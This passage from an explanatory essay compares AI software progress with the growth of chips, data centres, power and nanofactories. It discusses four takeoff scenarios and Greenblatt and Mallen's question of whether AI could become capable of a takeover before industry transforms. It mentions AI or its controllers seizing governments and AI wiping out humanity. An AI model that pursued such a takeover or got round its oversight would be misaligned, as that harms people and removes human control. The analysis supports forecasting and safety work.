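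When Forethought modeled AI taking over the research gradually instead of all at once, and adjusted r and the ceiling to match, the estimated probability of ten years of AI progress in one year rose to 32 percent. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a ceiling above the range Forethought considered, or a radically new kind of AI.

All these results assume that thinking can substitute for computing fairly well (σ is 1), which Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle. If σ is much lower, most of the new AI researchers would be waiting for chips, and self-improvement would depend on manufacturing almost from the start.

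### How fast chips, buildings and power are growing

In practice, the supply of chips is growing. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. By the end of March 2026, it was equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*.

The next table compares the growth of computing with the growth of the things it depends on. The first row and the figures for new computing capacity and data centre size come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The electricity figures come from two International Energy Agency (IEA) publications, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

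| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 360% | 5.5 months |
| World stock of AI computing, 2025 | 200% | 7.6 months |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
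| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| All electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |

Growth slows at each step from software toward the power grid. Computing can outgrow its electricity supply for a while, because newer chips do more work per watt and data centres still use only a small share of the world's power. As that share rises, computing's growth depends more on how fast the grid grows.

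Data centres can be built quickly. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt site into operation in 122 days. Gigawatt-scale sites, where a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, take between just over a year and 3.6 years, according to *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026).

Chip plants take longer to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. For now, AI companies can also take over capacity that makes chips for phones and other products. When Greenblatt and Mallen examined the question, AI used about 15 percent of TSMC's most advanced production. Fewer than three doublings would bring that to 100 percent, and further growth would need new plants or better chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow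 down due to increasing lead times* similarly argues that AI developers once rented a few chips, then had to buy tens of thousands, and now need new data centres and chip plants, which take longer.

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use differ widely. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts, up from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Ostrovsky calculates that if current trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by then, not far below the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. The IEA expects slow grid connections and shortages of gas turbines and chips to hold growth back. It also expects a shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

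Some of these limits are less strict than they seem. Power grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by just 0.25 percent, the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts without new power stations. Data centres using that extra power would still need chips.

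### Which comes first, the nanofactory or the AI

The Foresight Institute hoped that computers built by nanofactories would get around such limits and make advanced AI much easier to build. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (Hall, 2006) argued that AI might not need to wait for them.

Hall cited estimates that a machine equivalent to a human mind would need between 10 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second. By Hall's version of Moore's law, a million dollars bought 1 trillion operations a second in 2000 and would buy 1,000 trillion in 2010. Hall concluded that a large company could already afford an efficient design, and that "we only need to know how to program it." Hall expected atomically precise technology to keep Moore's law going through the 2020s, when even a detailed simulation of the brain would become affordable. But runaway AI could well arrive before the other big problems,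 because it didn't need full molecular manufacturing.

Hall was right that AI could advance without nanofactories, but wrong that the hardware was already good enough. The estimates covered the computing needed to run a mind but not to train one. Training a leading language model now takes about 10²⁶ calculations, according to Ostrovsky. The million-dollar computer Hall expected in 2010 would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. AI needed vastly more hardware, which conventional chip plants and enormous budgets provided.

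AI now seems to be arriving before nanofactories, the reverse of the order that the Foresight Institute hoped for. AI is already doing research, while the largest carbon pattern anyone has built by mechanosynthesis has 18 atoms. If nanofactories do come, AI will probably help design them, and the computers they make will go to AI systems that can already use them. If Drexler's estimate is right, those computers would need a millionth of the power for each computation, so the same electricity would provide as much growth in computing as about 15 years at 2.5-fold a year.

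Nobody knows how soon that could happen. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who predicts that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds the part of this argument about AI quite plausible, but hardly anyone has worked out how long the engineering would take.

### Four combinations

Thinking and manufacturing could each speed up or stay slow. Here, fast thinking means that software improvements alone produce several years' worth of AI progress in one year, and fast manufacturing means that factories, including chip plants, double in a year or less.

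If manufacturing and intellectual work both stay slow, AI will keep improving about as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy chips. Progress could continue for many years, but leads would be short. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models were only six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities. Owning hardware would be a longer-lasting advantage. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. AI would control only the machines people had built and connected to it. Governments would have years to respond and could track the growth through building permits and satellite images.

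Forethought simulated the case where intellectual work is fast but manufacturing is slow. AI could then improve itself a very long way, until software neared its limits or a shortage of experiments held it back. If three years of progress took one year, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to 18 months at today's pace. If ten years of progress took one, the lead would equal five years.

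Such a lead might not last, because a thief can copy software in hours and rivals would catch up once the leader neared the ceiling. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to turn it into something harder to copy, such as ownership of most of the chips or influence over a government. The AI would have little new machinery to control, so it would have to act mainly through software and people. Outsiders might have only months to respond. Most of the evidence would be inside one company, which might withhold it, as Anthropic withheld much of METR's report.

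Manufacturing could grow quickly while intellectual work grew slowly if AI became good enough to run robots but AI research kept getting harder. Hall listed factories where robots make humanoid robots as one possible route to take-off. In this scenario, AI would improve mainly because there were more chips to train it and more copies of it at work. Land, energy and minerals would matter more than clever software, so large countries would have an advantage over small companies.

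In this case an early start could be decisive. If two countries' industries double at the same rate and one starts a year earlier, it stays ahead by a factor of 2^(1 / doubling time in years).

| Doubling time | Advantage from starting a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

Forethought warns that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the leading country a decisive military advantage. AI would control a lot of machinery, though it might be no smarter than the people supervising it. With ordinary robots, people would probably have years to respond. If the number of industrial robots doubled every year from today's 5 million, it would take ten years to reach 5 billion, and the factories would be visible from satellites. Nanofactories would be harder to spot at first, because the early ones could fit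 in a basement, but their solar panels would soon reveal them.

If manufacturing and intellectual work both grow quickly, each removes the other's main limit. New plants supply chips to run more AI researchers, and the researchers design faster plants. Growth could continue until it reached limits on energy, land and materials. A lead in software could become a lead in factories, which would be much harder for a rival to copy. This case would give AI the most physical power and people the least time to respond.

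Fast manufacturing would have to begin in today's factories, and in Binder's model that transition takes several years. Even if thinking and manufacturing both became fast eventually, there would therefore probably be months or years of fast thinking and slow manufacturing first. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, which suggests that the world may be moving in that direction, though a doubled pace is still well short of three years' progress in one.

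### Could AI become dangerous before it transforms industry?

Greenblatt and Mallen asked whether a company could build AI capable of taking over the world before anyone had used AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its normal trend. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they think there is about a 75 percent chance that this would be feasible and a 60 percent chance that it would happen.

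The order matters because a huge expansion of chip production would give people warning. Everyone could see that AI was transforming the economy, and building the plants would take time. The AI company would also depend on outsiders. If it needed ASML's machines, for example, ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say in what happened next, including measures to make AI safer.

Greenblatt and Mallen think there are several ways a company could reach dangerous AI without this expansion, and not all of them need software progress to keep accelerating. A one-time speed-up from automated research or a single large advance in algorithms might be enough. A company could also buy a bigger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and most of the world's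 AI computing still belongs to or serves someone other than the leading AI developers. Expanding chip production is slow and difficult, so a company would probably avoid it if it could.

One reader replied that AI has always improved through more hardware, better algorithms and higher spending together. Hardware has always been the slow part, so the historical trend already reflects its slowness. The reader saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly pull ahead just as AI became capable of a takeover.

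Greenblatt answered that algorithms have been improving roughly three- to fourfold a year, while hardware has grown about fourfold and the effective research workforce about 1.6-fold. If most of the improvement came from researchers' work, returns to that work are high and AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware, but they couldn't if it came mostly from the growth in hardware. Greenblatt put the chance that software alone could sustain a long acceleration at about 50 percent, the same as Davidson and colleagues. The reader's argument is strongest if thinking is a poor substitute for computing.

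The two sides also need to agree on what counts as dangerous. Greenblatt and Mallen originally meant AI with more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding at a takeover, alone or with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. Another reader objected that today's AI might already qualify, because a country that was the only one to have it could take its time developing something better. Greenblatt then suggested counting AI as dangerous once governments and companies could no longer prevent a takeover through plausible action over a few months.

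Whether AI could pass that test without new factories depends on what a takeover requires. Forethought thinks many routes to takeover involve building new physical infrastructure that AI controls, and slow manufacturing would delay those takeovers. An AI that wiped out humanity before robots could run power stations and chip plants would soon run out of electricity and replacement parts, unless it quickly developed nanotechnology in an ordinary laboratory, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Nobody has shown how long that would take. A takeover with human help needs much less new infrastructure, because people who used AI to seize control of a government would also get its army, its power stations and the workers who keep them running.
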